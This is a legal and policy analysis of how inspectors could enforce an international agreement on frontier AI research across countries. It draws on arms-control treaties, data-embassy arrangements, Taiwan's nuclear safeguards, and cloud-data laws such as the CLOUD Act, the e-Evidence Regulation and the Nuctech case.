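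If B refused access, the Council could find it in violation and call for sanctions or the surrender of AI hardware. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military attacks on the hardware. The draft treats these as a last resort and requires credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence. Even so, B would give its advance consent under much heavier pressure than Belgium or Italy faced in 1987.

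Scher and colleagues defend a small Council on the grounds that it could change the rules quickly and that no agreement would work without the United States and China. They expect that other powerful states might negotiate for a seat, and that countries would join partly to keep access to AI chips. These are fair arguments for letting two countries decide quickly on an inspection, but weaker ones for letting them rewrite the terms on which everyone else admits inspectors. The draft could keep inspection decisions fast and still require a host country to agree to any change in its own duties.

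Consent to enter a building also leaves open what inspectors may do there. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes a proposed top level of AI auditing that combines short-notice visits with destructive testing of hardware samples, and reports that its designers thought it was not yet feasible. A host might allow inspectors to bring cameras but object to their cutting open a provider's chips. Like the missile hosts, B could insist on examining the team's equipment at the airport, and list the permitted tests in the agreement.

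### B and C under each arrangement

Suppose B and C follow the Convention's rule for private plants, so that each is the inspected state for the data centre on its own territory. The inspectors make two visits, which count against two separate limits if they are challenge inspections. B shows them the chips, and C shows them the agents' machines and any logs it can obtain. Both governments can truthfully say that they do not know what the research was for.

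The draft AI agreement would probably work the same way, because Article X links both access and the yearly limit to territory. But the agreement does not define the "Party being inspected". A could argue that it should be the one to approve the team because the lab is based there, and then refuse responsibility for a building in B. This matters less if A is the United States, which can veto the inspection anyway. If A is the United Kingdom, it has no vote on the Council and no clear role in the inspection.

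Under the missile model, A would be the inspected state at both sites, and B and C would be hosts. One government, A's, would then have to explain how the training in B and the agents in C were connected. It could also order the people who set the agents' goals to answer questions.

A would have to answer for private research it did not commission and might not know about. It could also be unclear which state is the home state. At the West Virginia site, for instance, the provider is British and the lab is American. The lab's home state is the better choice, because the inspection is about the research.

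B and C would be parties to the AI agreement as well as hosts, with their own duty not to host banned research. The countries that hosted American missiles, by contrast, were not bound by the treaty, so they could not violate it. If inspectors in B found that local officials had helped hide the project, or found undeclared chips that belonged to someone else, B itself would have to answer for that.

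A combined rule would therefore make A responsible for the lab's research, and B and C responsible for access, the accuracy of their declarations and anything else in their buildings. The rule could be based on paragraph 19 of the Verification Annex, with facilities "of an inspected State Party" replaced by computing capacity that a company from one party uses on another party's territory. This would also avoid separate agreements between each home state and each host country, which would take 300 negotiations if labs in 10 home states rented machines in 30 other countries.

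The weakness of a combined rule is that several governments would learn of an inspection in advance. If A, B and C all received notice at once, as paragraph 34 would require, any of them could warn the lab. The missile treaty reduced this risk by letting inspectors name the base only after they had landed. That worked less well in small countries. The Netherlands had one American missile base, so a Soviet team that landed at Amsterdam could only be going to Woensdrecht.

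Many hosts of AI data centres would also have only one or two sites large enough to interest an inspector. For them, the notice itself would have to trigger a ban on deleting logs and copying checkpoints. B and C would both need to accept that ban when they joined and apply it at the same time, because the lab could use its control plane to erase the logs in C as soon as it heard about a visit to B.

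## What if the host is outside the agreement or has given up jurisdiction?

Making the lab's home state responsible for the research and the host states responsible for access works only if all of them have joined the agreement. Country D, which holds the lab's backup checkpoint, has not joined, so it has no obligations to inspectors. A host that has joined may also be unable to open a data hall, because it has promised another country that host officials will not enter.

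### A party's facility in a non-party

Paragraph 20 of Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers facilities that a party has in a non-party state. The party must take "all necessary measures" to ensure that inspections can take place there and that the host accepts the inspectors on the party's own approved list. If the party still can't secure access, it must demonstrate that it took all necessary measures.

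The whole duty falls on the party, because the Convention cannot bind the host. A party that has tried everything and failed has still complied, but it has to prove how hard it tried.

Parties to the Convention give inspectors visas valid for at least two years and much the same immunity as diplomats, so a host cannot arrest them or seize their samples. A non-party has promised none of this. The party would have to negotiate visas, immunity and permission to bring in equipment long before any inspection, because the few hours between notice and arrival would be too short.

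Like the Host State rule, paragraph 20 covers only facilities "of" a state. The backup in D belongs to a private lab, so an AI agreement that copied the wording would give A no duty to act on it. Drafters would need to extend the paragraph to storage and computing capacity that a party's companies use abroad.

### What could A do about the backup in D?

Paragraph 20 does not list the necessary measures. For a checkpoint, the obvious candidates are setting contract terms, moving the data, and barring the location beforehand.

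A could require the lab's contract with the provider to include inspection rights and a duty to preserve the data once a request arrives. The contract would bind the companies but not D's government, which could refuse the inspectors visas or forbid the provider from handing over its records. A Gartner analyst quoted in *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) points out that ordinary cloud backups abroad remain "entirely subject to the host nation's courts, laws and warrants".

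Moving the data would be quicker. A could order the lab to copy the checkpoint to C, where inspectors could examine it the same day. If the provider's records in D included the checkpoint's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, inspectors could check that the lab had sent the right file. They would then know what the checkpoint contained without going to D, but not whether the lab had deleted the original or whether someone in D had already made another copy.

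The agreement could avoid some of these problems by requiring labs to keep the checkpoints of their most capable models only in places that the parties had approved. Nuclear agreements contain similar rules. Under one that American and Taiwanese representatives signed in 2013, certain sensitive materials, including separated plutonium, may be stored only in a facility that both sides have accepted. Neither side may send nuclear material outside its territory unless both agree.

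A lab could still make a secret copy, but inspectors would not have to enter D to prove the violation, because a log in C showing the file leaving for D would be enough. The disadvantage is that labs have good reasons to keep backups in distant countries, as the attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed. The rule would also take some business away from non-parties, which might encourage them to join.

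An AI version of paragraph 20 could therefore specify that A has not taken all necessary measures if it lets its lab store a checkpoint in D without first getting D's written consent to inspections.

### A non-party's facility inside a party

Paragraph 21 covers the reverse case. Suppose D's government runs its own chips in a compound in B that B has agreed to leave under D's control. B must then take all the measures that the Convention would require of both an inspected state and a host state. If B fails to get inspectors in, it too must show that it tried.

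B has more influence here than A has over a building in D, because B controls the roads, electricity supply and network cables outside the compound. The paragraph leaves open whether B would have to use that influence. B would probably argue that cutting off a foreign government's electricity goes beyond what is necessary.

The paragraph does not apply if the facility belongs to the party itself. If B put its own chips in D's compound, it could not use D's refusal to admit inspectors as an excuse. B would presumably owe inspectors the same access there as anywhere else on its territory.

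### Denying chips to non-parties

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues at the MIRI Technical Governance Team relies mainly on keeping chips out of non-parties. The team says parties would not export AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties, and would monitor their own clusters so that nobody in a non-party could use them remotely for forbidden work.

The team thinks this is feasible because few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The chips that non-parties already own would gradually break down or become obsolete. Countries that joined would gain access to the coalition's computing clusters, while those that stayed out might have their AI services banned from its markets.

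The team also discusses several objections:

- **One project is enough.** A single reckless project outside the agreement could cause the catastrophe that the parties had given up so much to avoid. The team accepts that a pause without global coverage cannot fully remove this risk.
- **Researchers can move.** Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of emigrants would help a non-party considerably. The team would deter them with the threat of arrest and offer them paid work on safer research.
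- **Parties can cheat through non-parties.** A government could secretly move its research to an unmonitored country. The team relies on the draft's interviews, embedded auditors and whistleblower protection.
- **Methods improve.** Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. The team replies that a country with little computing capacity would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

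The reply on algorithms is open to question. If computing needs keep falling threefold each year, the rate the draft itself cites, in five years 1,000 chips could do the work of 243,000 today. Progress would presumably be slower in a non-party, because much of it now comes from large labs that the agreement would restrain, but nobody knows how much slower.

Automated research also weakens the reply on emigration. If a model can do a researcher's work, a lab can send expertise to D by copying a checkpoint there, and no researcher has to emigrate.

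D would still need chips to use the checkpoint. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them to load. Compressing each parameter from two bytes to half a byte would cut that to seven, probably with some loss of quality. Export controls can keep D from running thousands of agents, but they are unlikely to stop it from getting seven chips. They would not apply to the storage system, because it contains no AI chips.

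Chip denial also does not get inspectors into D. The coalition would instead watch non-parties through its intelligence services. The draft's Protective Actions, which go as far as attacks on hardware, would apply to non-parties too. Unlike a party, which accepts that possibility when it joins, a non-party has not agreed to it, so the agreement could not by itself make an attack on its territory lawful.

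### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A data embassy is data or computing capacity located in one country but, by agreement or statute, subject to another country's law. Estonia set up the first after cyberattacks in 2007 showed how much it depended on its computers. It keeps copies of its land, population and business registers in a Luxembourg data centre so the government can keep working if it loses its servers at home.

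Article 3 of the *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Luxembourg Chambre des Députés, 2017) makes the premises "inviolable and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". No Luxembourg official, including judges, soldiers and police, may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. Luxembourg may presume that approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. Article 5 protects Estonia's equipment from every form of legal process, and Article 6 protects the data as state archives.

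The agreement on Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg is governed by international and European Union law, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg's law. The agreement gives people no immunity, and Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the centre is not legally an embassy. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, claimed more than this when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Rachovitsa's paper, presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), nevertheless describes the centre as having diplomatic status and examines what other states must do to protect it from physical and cyber interference.

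Inspectors would therefore need Luxembourg's consent to enter the country and Estonia's to enter the room. The emergency exception is meant for firefighters and would hardly cover a suspicion about what the servers were computing. Article 7 forbids any use that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with international law, so Luxembourg could object if Estonia trained a forbidden model there. But Luxembourg's remedies are slow. It could go to arbitration, where appointing the arbitrators might take more than three months, or end the agreement with 24 months' notice.

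Luxembourg could still help inspectors outside the protected premises, which are only the space set aside for Estonia. So inspectors could probably read electricity meters elsewhere in the building with Luxembourg's consent alone. Recording network traffic would be harder to justify, because Article 6 protects the confidentiality of the centre's communications.

Because the facility belongs to a state, the chemical rules fit it well. If an AI agreement copied them, the result would depend on which of the two countries had joined:

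| Estonia | Luxembourg | Result under the chemical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Party | Estonia is the inspected state and Luxembourg the host state; both owe access |
| Party | Non-party | Estonia must take all necessary measures to obtain Luxembourg's consent |
| Non-party | Party | Luxembourg must take all necessary measures to obtain Estonia's consent |
| Non-party | Non-party | Inspectors have no right of access |

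If both countries joined the AI agreement, the inviolability clause would not block inspections, because Estonia would already have promised its approval. The two governments could remove any doubt by adding an inspection clause to their bilateral agreement, which they can amend by mutual written consent. The third row is the dangerous case, because a country that wanted to avoid inspections could stay outside the AI agreement and place its chips in a data embassy on a party's territory.

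Estonia's servers hold public records and are unlikely to be used for AI research. But the legal arrangement that covers them matters more now that governments want to use it for AI.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the draft's data embassies as private data centres that host a foreign entity's data, applications and services under foreign law. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) summarises the draft's three kinds of hub. The "guest country" is the foreign state whose law applies in a private or extended hub. The last column is an inference, since the summaries mention no rule on international inspections.

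| Hub | What foreign law covers | Whose consent inspectors would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The whole hub, which operates exclusively under the guest country's law | Saudi Arabia's to enter the country, the guest country's to enter the hub |
| Extended | Work that an operator hosts for itself or its customers | The same two governments', with the operator's help |
| Virtual | The customer's content, under the law of a designated foreign state | Saudi Arabia's to enter the building, the designated state's to open the files |

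According to Pinsent Masons, the guest country in an extended hub would have to guarantee that the operator obeyed the relevant laws and followed international best practice. That would help inspectors, because a government that has given such a guarantee can hardly claim to know nothing about the operator. The guest country's position would be close to that of the United States at its missile bases in Europe.

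A virtual hub would be the most awkward to inspect. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* explains that the designated state's authorities would have powers of oversight, investigation and enforcement over the customer's content. Saudi officials might be able to let inspectors count the chips, but not read the agents' logs on the same machines. If the provider had customers from ten countries, the inspectors might need consent from ten more governments to inspect everything in one hall.

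Saudi Arabia could withdraw an approval to protect its national interests or because of a diplomatic dispute. Customers of a virtual hub might then keep their legal protection for a transitional period, for example 120 days. With that delay, withdrawing the approval would still punish a customer that refused inspection, but it would take effect far too late to preserve a checkpoint.

Saudi Arabia has not enacted the law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* still called it a draft in late August 2026. There is no sign that the government has adopted it since. Amazon planned to open its first Saudi cloud region this month, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Without a hub law, the region would open under ordinary Saudi law, which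 makes it much simpler to determine who can admit inspectors.

Bahrain has had a comparable law since 2018. It lets foreign states apply their own law to designated cloud services in Bahrain, with a separate approval for each provider.

Hubs could also complicate chip denial. Before the United States relaxed its export controls in 2025, analysts told Computer Weekly that the Saudi law might help the country obtain restricted AI chips, because it would give foreign operators' systems embassy status. The same ambiguity would arise under the draft AI agreement if Saudi Arabia stayed out and the United States joined, because an American hub near Riyadh would put chips on a non-party's territory but under a party's law. Drafters should treat those chips as exports, because Saudi Arabia would still control the land where they were located.

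In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a framework for negotiating data embassies, which they call digital embassies. Its five parts are political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operational rules. ComplexDiscovery's summary mentions independent audits, safety evaluations for AI, and a log of every access request, which an independent body such as a joint commission could review. The summary mentions no right of entry for international inspectors.

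The framework would still be a convenient place to add one. The legal part already covers disclosure to third parties, and a joint commission of the host and the guest country could decide on a visit together, so that neither could blame the other for a refusal. But the technical part would make inspection harder. It recommends confidential computing and end-to-end encryption with no keys held by intermediaries, so the host and the provider would have nothing readable to hand over. The guest country would have to order its own tenant to unlock the data.

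An AI agreement could deal with all these arrangements in one clause that barred parties from placing covered computing capacity under another country's law, or accepting such capacity abroad, unless both governments had consented to inspections in writing. The clause would apply to private, extended and virtual hubs, and would close the gap in the third row of the Estonian table.

### How inspectors work in Taiwan

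Taiwan could not sign such a clause in the ordinary way, because its political status prevents it from formally joining multilateral non-proliferation treaties, as the White House told Congress in 2014. But an AI agreement could hardly leave Taiwan out, since TSMC makes nearly all the chips that the agreement would control.

Nuclear inspectors have worked in Taiwan for decades. The United States carried out the first inspections under a 1955 agreement to supply Taiwan with civil nuclear technology. In 1964 the two governments transferred the task to the IAEA in a three-way agreement, which they replaced in 1971. Taiwan left the IAEA that year, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA* page, but the inspections continued.

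The replacement is in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). It works as follows:

1. The two governments jointly notify the IAEA of nuclear material and equipment that passes from the United States to Taiwan, normally within two weeks of its arrival.
2. The IAEA has 30 days to add the items to an inventory or to explain that it cannot safeguard them. A building goes on the inventory for as long as it contains listed material.
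3. While an item is on the inventory, the United States suspends its own right to inspect it, and the IAEA inspects instead.
4. If the IAEA can no longer verify an item, the item comes off the inventory. The American rights then revive, and the IAEA may give the United States the information it needs to use them.

The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, but an American statute kept the agreement in force. Two nominally unofficial bodies, the American Institute in Taiwan and Taiwan's representative office in the United States, signed the 2013 nuclear agreement. It came into force in June 2014, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Taiwan-U.S* page.

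The 2013 agreement requires IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities in Taiwan, and on any that its authorities control elsewhere, regardless of who supplied the equipment. If the IAEA stopped applying these safeguards, American representatives could examine designs, demand records and send people to every place needed to account for the material. Taiwan's office would have to approve those people but could not unreasonably refuse.

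Taiwan also accepted the wider access of the Additional Protocol in 1998, through an exchange of letters between its nuclear regulator and the IAEA. The IAEA makes routine and unannounced inspections. It avoids taking a position on sovereignty. In its 2025 safeguards report, it adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote and disclaims any opinion on the legal status of territories in the next (IAEA).

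For AI, the same two offices could sign an agreement that opened Taiwan's data centres and chip factories to an international inspectorate, with American inspections as the fallback. The rule that a building counts while it contains listed material would also suit AI chips, because owners can move them from one hall to another.

China would be a bigger obstacle than the legal form. The nuclear arrangement began before Beijing had a say in it, but the draft AI agreement would let China veto challenge inspections and see all the information the technical body received. Taiwan would be reluctant to admit inspectors whose findings about TSMC went to Beijing. Taiwan would need an exception that kept commercial and military secrets out of those reports, and China would have to agree to it.

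A similar arrangement could cover some states that choose not to join. The United States had inspection rights in Taiwan because it supplied the reactors and fuel, and it passed those rights to an international body. If D wanted AI chips, a supplier could require D to let the inspectorate visit the buildings that housed them, and to return the chips if it refused a visit. The draft's policy of denying chips to non-parties gives up that bargaining power. Conditional sales would put more chips in D, but inspectors would know where those chips were and have a right to see them.

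## How could a cloud provider be compelled to cooperate?

A treaty setting up these arrangements would bind the states that joined it, but the chips, logs and billing records mostly belong to companies, which are subject to national law. Each state would therefore need a law that turned its treaty obligations into duties for providers and labs. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to pass such a law. The American law is a useful example because it had to comply with a constitution that protects businesses against unreasonable searches.

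### How the United States opens a private chemical plant

The procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, starts with a written notice to the plant's owner and whoever is in charge of the premises. For a routine inspection, the government should deliver the notice within six hours of hearing from the Convention's secretariat. For a challenge inspection, the government chooses when to deliver the notice, which must include the evidence the requesting state supplied. If officials can't find anyone to give the notice to, they may post it at the site.

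The government then asks for consent, which the company may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If it refuses, officials need a warrant from a judge, who normally decides without hearing the company.

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Type of warrant | Administrative | Criminal |
| What the government must show | The site has to report data under the Convention, and the secretariat selected it by the agreed procedure | Probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law |
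| Limits | For most kinds of plant, one routine inspection per site per year | The warrant must describe the place and the things to be searched or seized |

Anyone who wilfully refuses, delays or disrupts an authorised inspection breaks the law. The original civil penalty was up to $25,000 for each day of refusal, and a knowing violation can also bring up to a year in prison.

The inspectors can examine records, files and equipment that bear on compliance. Under the U.S. Code, they can't see pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the Convention requires it. An FBI agent accompanies almost every team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies aren't allowed to, presumably so that companies don't have to fear an inspection for other reasons. Samples taken in the United States can't go to a laboratory abroad.

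The Commerce Department's rules also require a company to provide information within five working days when another state asks about a possible violation, according to the 2003 edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarification of Possible Non-Compliance with the Convention; Challenge Inspection Procedures*.

A clause in the American law lets the President refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security, but the Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The United States could therefore break its promise to other states while obeying its own law. If every party to an AI agreement copied that clause, each could close its most important data centres to inspectors.

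### What a cloud law would have to add

An AI lab could erase its logs between receiving notice of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival, whereas a chemical company can't do much to hide a reactor vessel in that time. The American notice also goes to the "occupant" of the premises, which in a rented data hall might mean the tenant. A cloud law should therefore require the provider to preserve the tenant's files, logs and network records before anyone tells the tenant about the inspection.

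A judge can identify a chemical plant by its address, but a tenant's share of a data hall may change within the hour, so it would make more sense for the warrant to name the tenant's account and everything linked to it, in all cloud regions. If a lab had several accounts, the warrant would need an entry for each, and the provider would have to search its customer records for accounts that the lab opened through subsidiaries.

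The protection for research data would also need rewriting, because research is what AI inspectors would come to examine. American law makes an exception for whatever the treaty requires, so an agreement could name agent logs, experiment code and checkpoints in its text. The ban on sending samples abroad is worth keeping in some form. Inspectors could test a checkpoint on an isolated machine in the country where they found it and leave without a copy.

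An AI law would have to let a government order a provider to suspend a job or an account, whereas chemical inspectors have no power to shut down a plant. It would also have to protect the provider from breach-of-contract suits by the customer. Without that protection, a provider that had sold tens of billions of dollars of capacity to one lab would have a strong reason to fight each order in court.

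A cloud provider can't decrypt data that a lab protects with confidential computing, so the law would need to require the lab to supply the keys or open the files itself.

Penalties would have to be much larger too. The European Union's Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the European Commission charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each working day that it holds up an inspection. For a company with $100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about $13.7 million a day, more than 500 times the original American chemical penalty.

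### American proposals on customers and remote access

None of this works if the provider doesn't know who its customer is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

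The training reports were based on President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. The identity checks were based on a separate order that President Trump issued in January 2021, so they kept their legal basis. But the department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

American export controls apply when someone ships an advanced chip to China, but they generally do not treat it as an export when a Chinese company rents the same chip in Malaysia over the internet. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department require a licence for such use. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

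These measures would help an inspectorate find foreign tenants and the companies that rent on their behalf, but they would not give anyone a right to inspect. Both are aimed at foreign customers. The identity checks would not cover an American lab that rents from an American provider, which is the most common arrangement at the frontier.

### Microsoft and the emails in Dublin

A provider may obey its home state's law and still dispute that the law covers what it stores abroad. In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin. It normally stored customers' emails near the location they entered when signing up, which it did not verify.

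The US government argued that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from within the United States and disclose them there, so nobody needed to go to Ireland. Microsoft replied that opening a customer's correspondence stored in Dublin was a search in Dublin, and that the United States should ask the Irish government for help under the two countries' legal assistance treaty.

In July 2016 an appeals court overturned the lower court's ruling for the government. It reasoned that the 1986 statute behind the warrant was mainly about privacy, that the invasion of privacy would take place where Microsoft accessed the emails, and that Congress had not clearly extended the statute abroad.

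On that reasoning, a lab could put its agents' logs beyond an American warrant by choosing a foreign cloud region. The rule was also hard to apply to networks like Google's, whose software split files into pieces and moved them between countries automatically, so the company could not always tell where an email was. In early 2017 a magistrate judge in Philadelphia declined to follow the appeals court and ordered Google to produce emails wherever they were stored.

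The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018 but never decided it. Congress changed the law in March, the government obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case in April.

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

The new law, the CLOUD Act, requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to preserve, back up or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. This settles the argument about Dublin for American courts, but it does not bind Ireland, which may still regard the disclosure as illegal.

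The duty to preserve records may be the most useful part for AI inspections. Under the older statute that the CLOUD Act extends, an American official can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request once, while the government seeks a court order. If country A in the four-country example were the United States, a letter to the provider's headquarters could protect the agents' logs in C and the backup in D before any inspector travelled. But the request covers only records that already exist, so the provider would not have to start recording anything new.

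Other features make the Act a poor fit. It gives the government no new grounds to demand data, so officials still need a warrant or another order under existing law. Because a warrant requires evidence of a crime, Congress would first have to criminalize the forbidden research. The Act covers storage and processing services that a company offers to the public, and a lab that leases a whole campus could argue that its landlord offers no such service. The Act also does not require a provider to decrypt anything or stop a training run.

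The Act also allows agreements under which a foreign government can send its orders directly to American providers. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first to conclude them. Requests between governments are much slower. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer one. But a foreign government may not use these agreements to target American citizens or companies incorporated in the United States, so a British inspectorate could not use one to get the logs of an American lab it suspected.

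### The European production order

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets authorities in one EU country send an order to produce data directly to a provider's designated office or legal representative in another, regardless of where the data is stored. It covers companies from outside the EU if they offer their services there. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. A second type of order requires the provider to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. Penalties can reach 2 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

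Like the CLOUD Act, the Regulation is for criminal cases. Except for a list of specified crimes, authorities can generally demand the content of files only if the suspected offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. A country that wanted to use the Regulation for AI inspections would have to make forbidden research an offence that serious.

The Regulation also says that when a provider stores data for another business, authorities should normally send the order to that business, because it controls the data. They may send it to the provider instead if they can't identify the business or if contacting it could harm the investigation. In AI cases, authorities might usually go to the provider, since a lab with warning could delete the evidence.

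The Regulation covers data-processing services only if storage is a defining part of them. The provider that keeps the agents' logs in C would qualify, but one that rents out bare chips in B might argue that it is not covered.

### An order to a company is not a right of entry

Both laws let a government obtain records from another country through a company it can punish, but neither lets its officials enter a data centre there. Under the Foreign SubsidiesRegulation, the Commission can order a company to submit to an inspection inside the EU. Outside the EU, it must notify the other country's government and can inspect only if that government does not object.

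Companies have less protection when inspectors stay within their own jurisdiction but ask for files held abroad, as a dispute over the Chinese security-scanner maker Nuctech has shown.

The EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024) describes how European Commission officials inspected the offices of two Nuctech subsidiaries, in Poland and the Netherlands, in April 2024 to find out whether Chinese subsidies had distorted the European market. The officials asked for several employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries replied that these employees were Chinese citizens and that the parent company kept their emails on servers in China. The Commission told the subsidiaries to preserve the emails and hand them over by 27 May. Two days after the deadline, the subsidiaries went to court.

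The Official Journal of the EU's *Case T-284/24* (2024) lists five grounds for the challenge. The two that matter most for cloud inspections are that the Commission could not demand information from a Nuctech company outside the EU and that obeying would force the group to break Chinese law. The subsidiaries also asked the court to suspend the Commission's demands while it considered the case.

The court's president refused in August 2024. The order relied partly on the Commission's powers in competition cases, which already extend to companies outside the EU whose conduct affects the European market. Otherwise, companies could frustrate investigations by storing data abroad. The subsidiaries had not explained why their staff could not open the emails from laptops in Europe. They had also not shown that the mailboxes held state secrets, or that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission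 and been refused.

On 21 March 2025, a judge at the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, also refused to suspend the demands. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), the judge treated possible Chinese fines as a loss that money could repair, and found the risk of criminal punishment too uncertain to justify a suspension. In December 2025 the Commission opened a full investigation.

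These decisions were about interim relief, so they did not settle whether the demands were legal. The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), by the law firm that represents the subsidiaries, gives the number of mailboxes as 21 and describes the main dispute as the meaning of "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". *Nuctech’s IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026) reports that the Commission's lawyers told the judges that businesses active in Europe must not hinder its investigations, while Nuctech defended its freedom to organise its own computer systems. MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid* reports that Nuctech also said it had handed over digital information "under duress". The court had not ruled by mid-June, so the March 2025 decision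 is the latest known ruling.

### Access is a better test than location

If the Commission wins, the test of access would suit AI research well. The logs in C and checkpoints in D would count as accessible to the lab because its administrators can reach them from A. Inspectors could ask for them in A, however many regions or providers the lab used. The test would work less well against a provider, which may hold a tenant's encrypted files but be unable to read them.

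Companies could also set up their systems to fail the test. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) advises multinationals to consider whether they can separate their computer systems so that a local subsidiary has no access to data elsewhere. A lab could do this by, for example, letting only its staff in D open the backup. An AI agreement could counter this by requiring each lab to give its headquarters access to every checkpoint and every agent's logs. A lab whose headquarters lacked that access would then be violating the agreement, whatever the files contained.

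Skadden also contrasts the Nuctech decision with British rulings that gave regulators less reach. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not compel KBR, an American engineering company, to produce documents it held abroad. KBR had a British subsidiary but did no business of its own in Britain, and Parliament had not clearly given the office power over foreign companies. A legislature that wants an AI law to cover records held abroad should therefore write that into the text, as Congress did after the Microsoft case.

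### Laws that forbid cooperation

The host state's own law may forbid the company to answer. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. In the Nuctech case, the companies also cited China's laws on personal information and state secrets. Under the secrets law, people directly responsible for a disclosure can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

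On 15 May 2026, a month after the hearing, China's Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's demands improper and ordered that no organisation or individual carry them out or help to do so. The newsletter Geopolitechs translates the short order in *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) and interprets it as covering lawyers, technicians and service providers as well as Nuctech. On that reading, a cloud company's engineers in China could not retrieve a file for a foreign authority either.

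China issued a second order in August over a Commission investigation of the online retailer JD.com and its planned takeover of the German company Ceconomy. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry complained that the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it unrelated to the case. Both orders are based on regulations that China issued in April 2026.

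The May order removes one weakness in Nuctech's argument. In 2024 the court could point out that nobody had asked for China's permission, whereas now the Chinese government has openly refused it. But the court also held that it must judge the Commission's demands under EU law, so a clearer Chinese prohibition may not change the result.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU law or the law of a member state. Checkpoints, code and most experiment logs are non-personal data. EU countries will recognise an order from a foreign court or authority if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions,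 such as requiring orders to be specific and give reasons, and allowing a court there to review the provider's objection.

If C were an EU country and A the United States, an order for the agents' logs in C based only on US law could put the provider in legal difficulty. An order made under an AI agreement that both had joined would have a proper legal basis. The Data Act normally requires the provider to tell the customer about a request before answering it, but it lets law enforcement delay that notice.

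This is the best argument for putting orders to companies in the agreement instead of leaving them to each home state. Every party could agree to a clause approving in advance, under its own secrecy and data laws, any disclosure that inspectors properly request. China could hardly denounce a request as unlawful foreign jurisdiction if it had consented to the procedure. Countries outside the agreement could still forbid disclosure, so D could order the provider's local staff to withhold the backup.

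### How courts choose between two laws

When no treaty resolves the conflict, the court that issued the order usually decides, and it tends to favour its own state's law. The leading American case arose from the crash of a French-made aircraft in Iowa. The manufacturer, Aérospatiale, argued that French law made it a crime to send the requested documents to an American court, and that the plaintiffs should use an international convention on evidence instead. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs did not have to use the convention first, and that the French law did not take away an American court's power to order disclosure.

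Before issuing such an order, judges are meant to weigh factors including how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and what each country stands to lose. Geopolitechs observes that American courts have nearly always found their own country's interest stronger. The CLOUD Act adds a formal procedure for providers to object, but only when the customer is a foreigner living abroad and the conflicting law belongs to a country with a CLOUD Act agreement.

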